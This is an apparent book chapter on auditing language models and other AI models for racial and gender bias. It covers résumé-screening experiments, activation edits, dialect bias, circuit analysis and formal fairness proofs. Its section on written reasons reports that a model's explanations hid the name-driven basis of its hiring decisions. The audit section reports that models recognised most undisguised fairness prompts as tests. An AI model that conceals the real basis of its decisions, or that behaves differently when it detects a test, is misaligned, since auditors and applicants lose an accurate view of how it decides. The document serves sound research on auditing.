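Karvonen and Marks tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the work used about 110 real résumés from information technology. They gave the models each résumé under names that signalled different races or sexes, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. They then measured the gap in interview rates between the two versions.

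With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no gap. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of 6 to 9 percentage points between Black and white applicants. In Mistral Small, an open-weights model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, and 15 with particular instructions. Every gap that the added details produced favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

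The gap under Meta's text vanished when the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the careers page's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same size when they deleted it. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Nobody has yet explained why a description of a company has this effect.

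The models' decision rule was already unfair during the simple test, but that test sampled only one of the two kinds of prompt the rule covered, much as the lender's files contained no freelancers under Rule 3. The résumés all came from one field, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The findings still show that a clean result from a short prompt is weak evidence of how a model will treat cases in a longer one.

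### Moving race and sex to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gap by editing the activations of four models with open weights. They learned the edit from a separate collection of invented decision scenarios and applied it to the real résumés. It has four steps, which they carried out at every layer:

1. Run the scenarios through the model and average the activations for each group, for example for Black and for white applicants. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
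2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation so that the most variable units don't dominate, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the point halfway between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Whenever the model processes a new résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u, and do the same for sex.

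Suppose a layer has two activations with equal spread, and the group averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction of race is then (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 2. An applicant with activations (3.5, 4) ends up with (2, 4). The edit gives every applicant the same value along the direction of race and leaves the other activation unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint was simpler and worked for two of the models in early trials, but it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

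After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The loss in general ability, measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from negligible to noticeable. The table also shows how often each model recommended an interview when the prompt contained realistic details.

| Model | Exam score before | After | Interview rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
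| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in the smallest model's rate. If the edit had only raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, two gaps of 12 points, one for race and one for sex, would account for a rise of about 12 points at most. The edit probably also made this model more likely to offer interviews in general.

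### What the edit shows about the cause

Changing the models' internal values along particular directions nearly closed the gap, which shows that the gap depends on those values. A probe could have shown that the models encode race, but not that this encoding affects the gap. The directions came from different text, so the researchers had not fitted them to the résumés. Before the edit, models in the college test favoured applicants with ties to the historically Black colleges, and prestige or region could have explained this. Editing along a direction learned from signals of race in unrelated scenarios removed most of that gap too, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

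The direction includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of scenarios, including any associations between the names and social class. Because the edit changes every word at every layer, it doesn't show where the model combines race with the rest of the résumé or what role the careers page plays. Comparing it with equally large edits in random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, would help show whether any edit of this size would close the gap.

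A gap near zero also doesn't mean that the model makes the same decision for both members of every matched pair. Suppose 8% of résumés get an interview only under a Black name and 7% only under a white one. The gap in interview rates is 1 percentage point, but the name changed the outcome for 15% of the résumés. A matched-pair test that reports only the difference in rates can hide opposite effects, just as a parity test can. Counting the decisions that change, as Galhotra and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

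Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict from models' internal activations which ones would develop a gap. They used simple prompts, on which all the models looked fair, and measured how strongly features related to race or sex influenced the answer. Models in which these features had more influence tended to show larger gaps under realistic prompts. If that pattern held up, an auditor could find a problem before any outcome test revealed it. But the researchers looked at only a few models, worried that the pattern might be due to chance, and could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

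### Earlier and narrower interventions

Causal work on bias in language models began with much smaller systems. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied GPT-2, which tends to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she". They replaced "nurse" with "man", measured how much of the effect on the pronoun passed through each neuron and attention head, and found that a small part of the network carried most of it.

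*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers repaired a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Because sex and profession matched in every biography, no outcome test on those biographies could have shown which one the classifier used. The researchers broke its activations down into features that a person can often interpret and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier became much better at recognising male nurses and female professors. The researchers could correct the shortcut without any examples that exposed it, but they still needed such examples to confirm that the repair had worked.

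### Edits that fail under a new prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for the part of a model's activations that carries race. They gave Gemma 2B, a small model, invented university applications with grades, activities, recommendation letters and a name. They then searched for a set of directions with a specific property. If H(t) is the activation for one applicant and H(s) for another, the edited activation is

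H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

where P picks out the part of the activation that lies along those directions and P⊥ picks out everything else. Training chose the directions so that the edit changed the decision in the same way as giving the first applicant the second one's name. The best set, 500 dimensions out of 2,048, matched the effect of a change of name in 85% of test cases.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced this part of the activation with its average over all races. For each set of qualifications, they measured how much the decisions varied across Asian, Black, Latino and white names, then averaged these spreads to get a bias score from 0 to 50. Opposite effects on different applicants can't cancel out in this score. The table shows the results of using the directions learned from one admissions prompt in other settings.

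| Where they applied the edit | Bias score before | After | Acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated openly | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The edit carried over from admissions to hiring. It failed when the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list, because the model rejected almost everyone, which lowers the bias score without making the decisions fairer. When the prompt stated race openly, averaging the entire layer worked about as well as editing the race directions, so those directions had no special role. Results for a second model, LLaMA 3.2, were weaker. Even on the original prompt, the edit overshot, turning a 12-point gap in acceptance rates favoring white applicants over Black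 applicants into a 5-point gap favoring Black applicants.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and chose their training scenarios partly to test whether their edit would generalize better. It did, but the two methods differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one direction for race at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single layer.

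Locating the neurons that respond to a group doesn't show which way they push the output. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and switched off the neurons whose activity changed most. A small Llama model kept 99.5% of its performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge with no more than 40 neurons switched off, but measured bias rose in some cases and fell in others. The method ranked neurons by the size of the response and ignored its sign, so it selected both neurons that pushed towards a stereotype and neurons that pushed against it.

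### A children's clinic and a risk score

Work on clinical decisions has also used activation edits. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (November 2026), Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran tested one on TabPFN, which has the same basic architecture as a language model but reads tables. One of their two data sets covers 1,686 small children who might have a urinary tract infection, and includes race among its seven yes-or-no predictors. The other is the COMPAS data on reoffending.

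The researchers made one set of matched records by changing only race, and another by having a language model also change whatever it judged race would have affected, along the lines of counterfactual fairness. They discarded about a third of the rewritten medical records and a quarter of the COMPAS ones because they failed a consistency check. They then took the difference in activations between the original and changed records as a direction, and added a fixed amount of it to the activations at one layer.

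This reduced the effect of race on predicted probabilities by 0.02 to 0.15 in seven of eight combinations of direction and data set, and increased it by 0.17 in the eighth. Directions from one data set often worked on the other, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents race in a similar way across tasks.

The evidence for that is thin. The researchers chose the layer by disabling each one in turn, and even the most important layer accounted for only 1.6% of the effect of race. Their edit also added the same vector to both records, which leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved both groups to the same point. The predictions can therefore move closer only through the effect of the shift on later layers, for instance if it pushes both probabilities towards an extreme where no feature matters much. To distinguish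 this from a real reduction in the use of race, the researchers would need to check whether the effects of fever and age also shrank.

### Dialect and other indirect signals

Models may show no bias when asked directly about a group and still judge its members harshly when membership is only implied. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest being GPT-4. In one experiment, a defendant faced an unspecified charge, and the only evidence was a text in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the time for texts in African American English and 62.1% of the time for texts in standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. The texts had no bearing on guilt, so nothing about the case could justify either difference. The models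 also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked about the group openly, but all negative when the prompt contained only the dialect. The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which its developer had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. When the prompt named the group, the favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. With dialect alone, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that training corrected the kind of answer people thought to check. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain it.

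*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models that looked unbiased under direct questioning still reproduced common stereotypes in two other tasks. One task adapted the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people link groups with words. The other had models choose between candidates for a role.

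Three papers from 2026 suggest that newer models still respond to dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* bases the conclusion in its title partly on 144,402 answers from 19 models about matched texts in two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* compares ratings of single tweets with ratings of two versions shown together. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that all six models tested assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. That result may reflect only how much standard English the training data contain. But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 chose African American English 63% of the time after a passage in that dialect.

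Phrasing can also affect a model's answers when a name has no measurable effect. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe" and "we", and the other used features associated with men. Four older models tended to answer the first version in plainer and less formal language. Adding a typically male or female name for the sign-off had no measurable effect. In a small Llama model, a probe still identified the gender of the name with 72% accuracy, so the model encoded it without visibly using it. The probe identified the style of phrasing with 99% accuracy.

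Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. Their probes make this doubtful, because the signals for name and phrasing appeared to lie in largely separate directions. The rewriting may also have altered the request. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts kept the original task, but "Let's compose an email together" invites a different reply from "Compose an email". Either way, people who write in this style would get plainer documents.

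### When the test creates or hides a gap

Even with the same résumés and names, an audit can find bias against men if it asks about hiring and bias against women if it asks about pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 résumés. The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified, but most of them offered women lower pay.

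The gap between groups can also depend on how the prompt describes the candidate. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write an email telling a named applicant the result of an application, without specifying the result. When the prompt didn't mention qualifications, Mistral-7B accepted 77% of white women and 77% of white men. When it called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 43% of the women and 53% of the men.

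In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested such effects on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name.

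None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points. They tested the method by planting artificial gaps in the rankings. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it didn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in hiring rankings, but not in lending or triage.

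The order of the list had a clearer effect. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The difference between those two effects is not significant, so position mattered about as much as any demographic signal and perhaps more. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first, instead of rotating the order, could therefore create a gap that the model would not otherwise show, or hide a small one in the other direction.

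Showing the model identical applications side by side is also uninformative. When four candidates had the same application and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were suppressing a racial preference. In their own words, the models described 89% of these prompts as tests of fairness or bias. When the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications to disguise the test, the share fell to 2%. Given a multiple-choice question instead, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised prompts, but they also picked it for 74% of disguised prompts that contained no demographic comparison, because the question suggested that answer.

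Vohra and Ravikiran caught a similar error in their own work. In one check, rewording the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. When both groups had the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

These results are encouraging about names, but they don't refute Karvonen and Marks's findings. The prompts were minimal, without a careers page or a demand to accept only the best tenth, and the models of 2025 also looked fair under minimal prompts. Testing the newer models with realistic prompts would show whether the problem has gone. The study used names as its only signal, so it also doesn't cover dialect.

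### Written reasons

Reading a model's explanations can miss differences in treatment that matched-pair tests detect. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations wherever a model that gave reasons showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any that mentioned race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's name and pronouns, but none of the reasoning mentioned race or sex.

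One of these résumés described a long career in military computing. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that her skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the same résumé carried the name Todd Baker, the model wrote that he lacked experience in technology companies and rejected him. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so an auditor who saw only one would have no reason to object.

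A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by choosing each word to fit the text so far. An explanation written after a decision can't have caused it, and the model can produce one without using any record of the computation behind the decision. Reasoning written before the decision can affect it, but the name may already have influenced which strengths and weaknesses appear in that reasoning. In exploratory work, Karvonen and Marks found hints that models may process race and sex internally without mentioning them in their written reasoning, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

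*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) shows that an explanation depends little on who made the decision. Veldanda gave five models a decision in the prompt and asked them only to justify it. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision about the same person, and apart from four technical failures, they did.

Veldanda mainly wanted to know whether explanations differ between groups. He measured the absolute difference between the explanations for two people, in length, tone and other respects, and tested whether it was greater than zero. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any two texts differ in length, and the test would also find a "disparity" between two people from the same group. The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations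 for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. Comparisons by race showed no significant difference. Four of the 25 signed comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

Shorter explanations can harm people even if the decisions are fair, because an applicant who receives fewer reasons has less to contest. An auditor can test for this by comparing the model's explanations as well as its decisions. The comparison should include pairs of names from the same group, to show how much explanations vary when the name changes but the group does not. That matters most for erratic models such as Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person in a pair and several paragraphs about the other.

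## What a mechanistic audit can certify

When Karvonen and Marks edited a language model's activations and the gap between Black and white names nearly disappeared, they learned something about the résumés and prompts they had tried. An employer would also want to know about next year's applicants. A certificate has to state which property it guarantees, for which inputs, on what assumptions and with what chance of being wrong. Auditors can offer three kinds of support for such a claim:

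- A statistical bound gives a range for a metric, such as the gap in approval rates, in a stated population.
- A formal proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated region, whether or not anybody has tried it.
- An expert's judgement draws a conclusion about the model from internal evidence, such as probes and causal interventions.

A mechanistic audit usually ends in an expert's judgement. People who reject parity tests because equal rates don't show which decision rule a model uses should be just as strict about what that judgement fails to show.

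### A confidence interval for a parity gap

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applicants at random from each group, and the lender approved exactly half of each sample. The estimated gap is zero. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. If the auditor tolerates gaps of up to five points, the interval falls within the tolerance and the model passes. With a tolerance of two points, the auditor would need about 4,800 people per group. If the samples are random, about 5% of intervals calculated this way do not contain the true gap.

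Hartmann and colleagues, who used 144 queries to measure a gap in the ranking of toxic comments, obtain their interval differently. They fit small models to the answers so far and look for the two that match those answers but imply the largest and smallest gaps. They then query the comments on which these two models disagree most. In the test on comments, the interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. It did so less often when they audited GPT-4.1-mini on short biographies, because the small models resembled GPT-4.1-mini less closely. They advise treating the interval in such cases as a working guide, not a guarantee.

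They also warn that their bounds certify only the audited metric, on the audited input distribution, at one moment. A model with a tight interval around zero can still cause harm that the metric doesn't measure, and the certificate is out of date once the model is updated.

The choice of inputs can greatly affect an audit's result. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors testing the same model, each on their own share of a collection of comments. When the shares were similar, the middle 90% of the auditors' estimates spanned 0.14. When the shares differed sharply, it spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

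### From a mechanism to untested inputs

Mechanistic evidence promises to reach further. Anyone who reads the weights of the single unit that computes Rule 1 knows how it will treat every possible applicant. For a real network, the argument goes like this:

- The auditor has correctly identified the mechanism that produces the model's decisions.
- The mechanism is complete, so nothing else in the network changes a decision.
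- It works in the same way on inputs that nobody has tested.
- So the auditor can tell from the mechanism how the model will treat those inputs, and whether group membership will make a difference.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that a circuit, a part of a network that carries out a particular task, could justify broader trust if it works regardless of content. Its example is the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same circuit for ordinary addition and for working out which month comes six months after August. Someone who understood that circuit would have some reason to expect correct answers to sums they had never tried. In lending, the equivalent would be a single circuit that weighs income against debt for every applicant.

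### The clock and the pizza

Identifying a mechanism is difficult even in a tiny network with a familiar task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their networks added numbers modulo 59, so there were only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

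They found networks that answered perfectly but seemed to use different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. A "clock" network adds the two angles. A "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The resulting scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

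pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores favour the correct sum, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre, in no particular slice, and every answer scores about zero. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a pizza network and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. An auditor who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms that such figures are a poor guide by themselves. On artificial data generated from either algorithm, a description designed for the other still explained 81% of the variation.

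Other researchers then disputed that there were two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza both implement a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of units together, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found almost the same geometry in the "clock" network as in the "pizza" network, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice in networks of this kind.

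These researchers had access to every weight and could test every possible input, yet two and a half years after the original study they still disagreed about whether two small networks use the same algorithm. A loan model would be harder to audit, because nobody knows in advance which algorithms to look for.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

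The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units were computing. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing an internal value had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether, so even causal interventions didn't single out one explanation of this network.

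The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Nobody can count the interpretations for a large language model, so the problem may be milder there, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes it is to show why.

They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful for predicting and controlling the network. That is enough for an audit if every explanation that fits the tests implies that group membership has no effect, since the auditor then doesn't need to choose between them. But explanations that fit all the tests so far can still make different predictions about new inputs. "The model reads declared income for everyone" and "the model reads payroll deposits for group B" both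 fit the lender's 200 applicants, but they make opposite predictions about a freelancer in group B.

### What a circuit leaves out

Researchers often look for a circuit in a language model by disabling connections one at a time and discarding those that hardly affect the output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) for a task in which a model must copy a word from earlier in a sequence. In the largest of their five models, the circuits kept about 3% of the connections. In all but the smallest model, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the data used to find it.

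That result is useful for studying how models copy words. For fairness, the decisions that the circuit doesn't explain could be the ones that matter. Suppose a circuit reproduces 95% of a lending model's decisions about 2,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. If the other 100 decisions all concern group B, the explanation is wrong for one in ten people in that group.

The way researchers score a circuit can also overstate its accuracy. One common method keeps all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

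Disabling a component can make it look unused when it isn't. Researchers have found that when they switch off important attention heads, other heads increase their contribution to compensate. If disabling the part of a loan network that carries sex changes no decisions, the network may have used that part before the edit and switched to a backup afterwards.

A circuit made of whole attention heads also can't show distinctions inside a head. Sparse autoencoders try to show them by rewriting activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested probes built on such features in difficult conditions, such as scarce data and noisy labels, and found that they did not consistently outperform simpler probes. An auditor who finds no feature for race on the list therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't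 represent race.

### New data and new settings

A circuit, like an approval rate, is estimated from a sample of inputs, so another sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For three models and three tasks, they redrew the examples 100 times from the same data and repeated the circuit search each time. The overlap between two circuits, defined as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.56. It was about 0.8 with newly generated examples or paraphrased prompts.

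Changing the search settings could make far more difference. In one task, a version of Llama 3.2 had to complete a sentence with a year later than the one given. Six of the seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of examples, yet one of those six circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one. Circuit searches can therefore be underspecified in much the same way as training, because many circuits can score equally well but differ internally.

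The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. They distinguish instability, some of which may be noise that better methods could remove, from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if the data set changes by no more than a stated amount. It also cites work that uses formal verification to show that a fixed circuit stays faithful to the model under small changes to the input. These are real certificates, but they cover narrow properties, and a stable circuit can still leave out the component that responds to group membership.

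Larger changes in the input can make a model use different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) created several versions of each of four tasks, varying surface features but keeping the relation between question and answer the same. A circuit found on one version remained faithful to another in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested. Similarly, an auditor who studies a hiring model with short prompts could find a circuit that doesn't explain the model's decisions when the employer adds a careers page to the prompt.

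### When two groups have different circuits

If an auditor extracts one circuit from group A's applications and another from group B's, and their overlap is only 0.43, that may not be evidence that the model reasons differently about the two groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a copying task the same and varied only how common the words were. They extracted three circuits for each word-frequency band and compared circuits within and across bands.

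| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The differences are statistically significant in every model, but the overlap of 0.43 between bands is only slightly below the 0.446 that repeated searches within one band give. The researchers then added the connections that appeared only in one band's circuits to the core that all the bands shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. They concluded that the circuits looked specialised but carried out the same computation.

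By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2's circuits for the same grammar task overlapped substantially when the prompts followed one template, but hardly at all between templates. This is better evidence of a real difference in processing, though running each circuit on the other template would test it more directly.

A study of protected groups needs the same control. The auditor should split group A at random into two halves, extract a circuit from each half and measure their overlap, then repeat this many times and do the same with group B. This measures how much circuits differ when group membership stays the same. The auditor should then compare circuits from A and B, using the same number of applicants per circuit. A difference between the groups needs explaining only if the overlap between groups is clearly lower than the overlap within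 them.

A difference between the two groups' circuits may still come from the applicants rather than the model. If group B contains more freelancers, its circuit will include more of the components that read invoices, even if the model judges every freelancer by the same rule. The auditor can rule this out by extracting both circuits from matched records that differ only in what signals group membership. The auditor can then run each group's circuit on the other group's records to see whether the differences between the circuits affect any decisions.

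Whether two circuits count as different also depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a standard method for searching a network of points, which one program can implement with a linked list and another with a queue. The programs differ step by step but use the same search strategy. A description can also be too coarse. For example, "Approve people who show a particular sign of reliability" fits both halves of Rule 2 but omits that the sign differs by group. An auditor should therefore choose the level before looking at the results, and it should be detailed enough to distinguish which features the model reads.

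### An error rate for expert judgement

An expert's conclusion could come with an error rate if somebody measured how often such conclusions are wrong. One way would be to train a set of loan models, build Rule 2 into some of them, and ask auditors to identify those models without telling them how many have the rule.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a small test of this type. They trained models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed with separate experiments that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Their method detected the difference in all six. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only miss rates above 39%, because a method that misses 39% of such models would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Twenty successes in a row would lower this limit to 14%.

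The test set should also include models without the planted rule, to count false alarms. Even then, the error rate would apply only to planted differences, which may be easier to find than differences that arise by accident in training.

### Proof over a region of inputs

Formal verification doesn't require anyone to explain how the network works. The auditor states a property, such as f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every record x in some region, and a program tries to prove it from the weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the program makes two copies of the network, gives them records that must match in everything except the protected attribute, and checks whether the outputs can differ. If they can, the program may find an example, which anyone can check by running the model. If it proves that they can't,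 the result covers every record in the region.

A very simple model shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many applicants. Let income range from 0 to 1 and let

score = income + 0.1 × g

where g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. For incomes from 0.6 to 1, the score is at least 0.6 whichever group the applicant belongs to, so the lender approves everyone and group makes no difference. For incomes from 0.3 to 0.6, the scores run from 0.3 to 0.7, which includes the cut-off, so the program has to divide the range further. It will eventually reach an income such as 0.45, where the lender approves applicants in group A and rejects those in group B. In a real network, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains, leading programs calculate such bounds for every unit.

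This method would expose Rule 3 if the region included people with a steady income and no payroll deposits. Rule 4 would pass, because it gives both groups the same decisions. Formal verification can therefore certify that two groups face the same decision rule, but not that the model computes it the same way for both.

Researchers have proved such properties for small networks that read tables. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) analysed networks over the entire space of possible records in American census data. It argues that running time depends more on the size of the region analysed than on the size of the network. To show this, it narrowed the region in stages to single white blue-collar workers in private employment aged up to 53, who make up 0.009% of the space. In *Fairify* (2022), Sumon Biswas tested a method on 25 networks from real-world sources.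 The method divides the inputs into regions and, in each region, removes the units that stay inactive there, which makes the proof easier.

*NNV3* (2026) reports certificates for individual people in the census data. When only the sensitive attribute could change, it verified 87% to 89% of the cases for two networks, in less than a second each. The share fell when the other features could also vary slightly. A missing certificate may mean that the decision does change, or only that the method could not determine whether it does.

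*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains that fairness across a whole network is a property of all pairs of inputs, so certificates for selected records and the inputs around them can't establish it. Checking all pairs is much harder. No known verification method is fast in every case, although programs have improved greatly in recent years. With the method in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022), the number of regions to analyse grows exponentially with the size of the model.

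That paper also uses proofs to calculate group metrics. It finds the regions that lead to each decision and adds up the probability that an applicant falls into them. The result can be exact, but only for the assumed distribution of applicants, a limitation it shares with parity tests.

A proof about the group column, like a matched-pair test, doesn't detect proxies. A failed proof also doesn't repair the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points this out and proposes building the guarantee into training.

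For networks too large to analyse exactly, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. The compute it needs depends mainly on how much compute the network takes to run. Its result is not certain, so it is closer to a statistical bound than to a proof. None of these fairness proofs covers a language model that reads free text. Free text has no column for group, so the auditor would first have to define which pairs of texts count as the same application from different groups.

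## What auditors must measure and may inspect

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without an adequate business reason.

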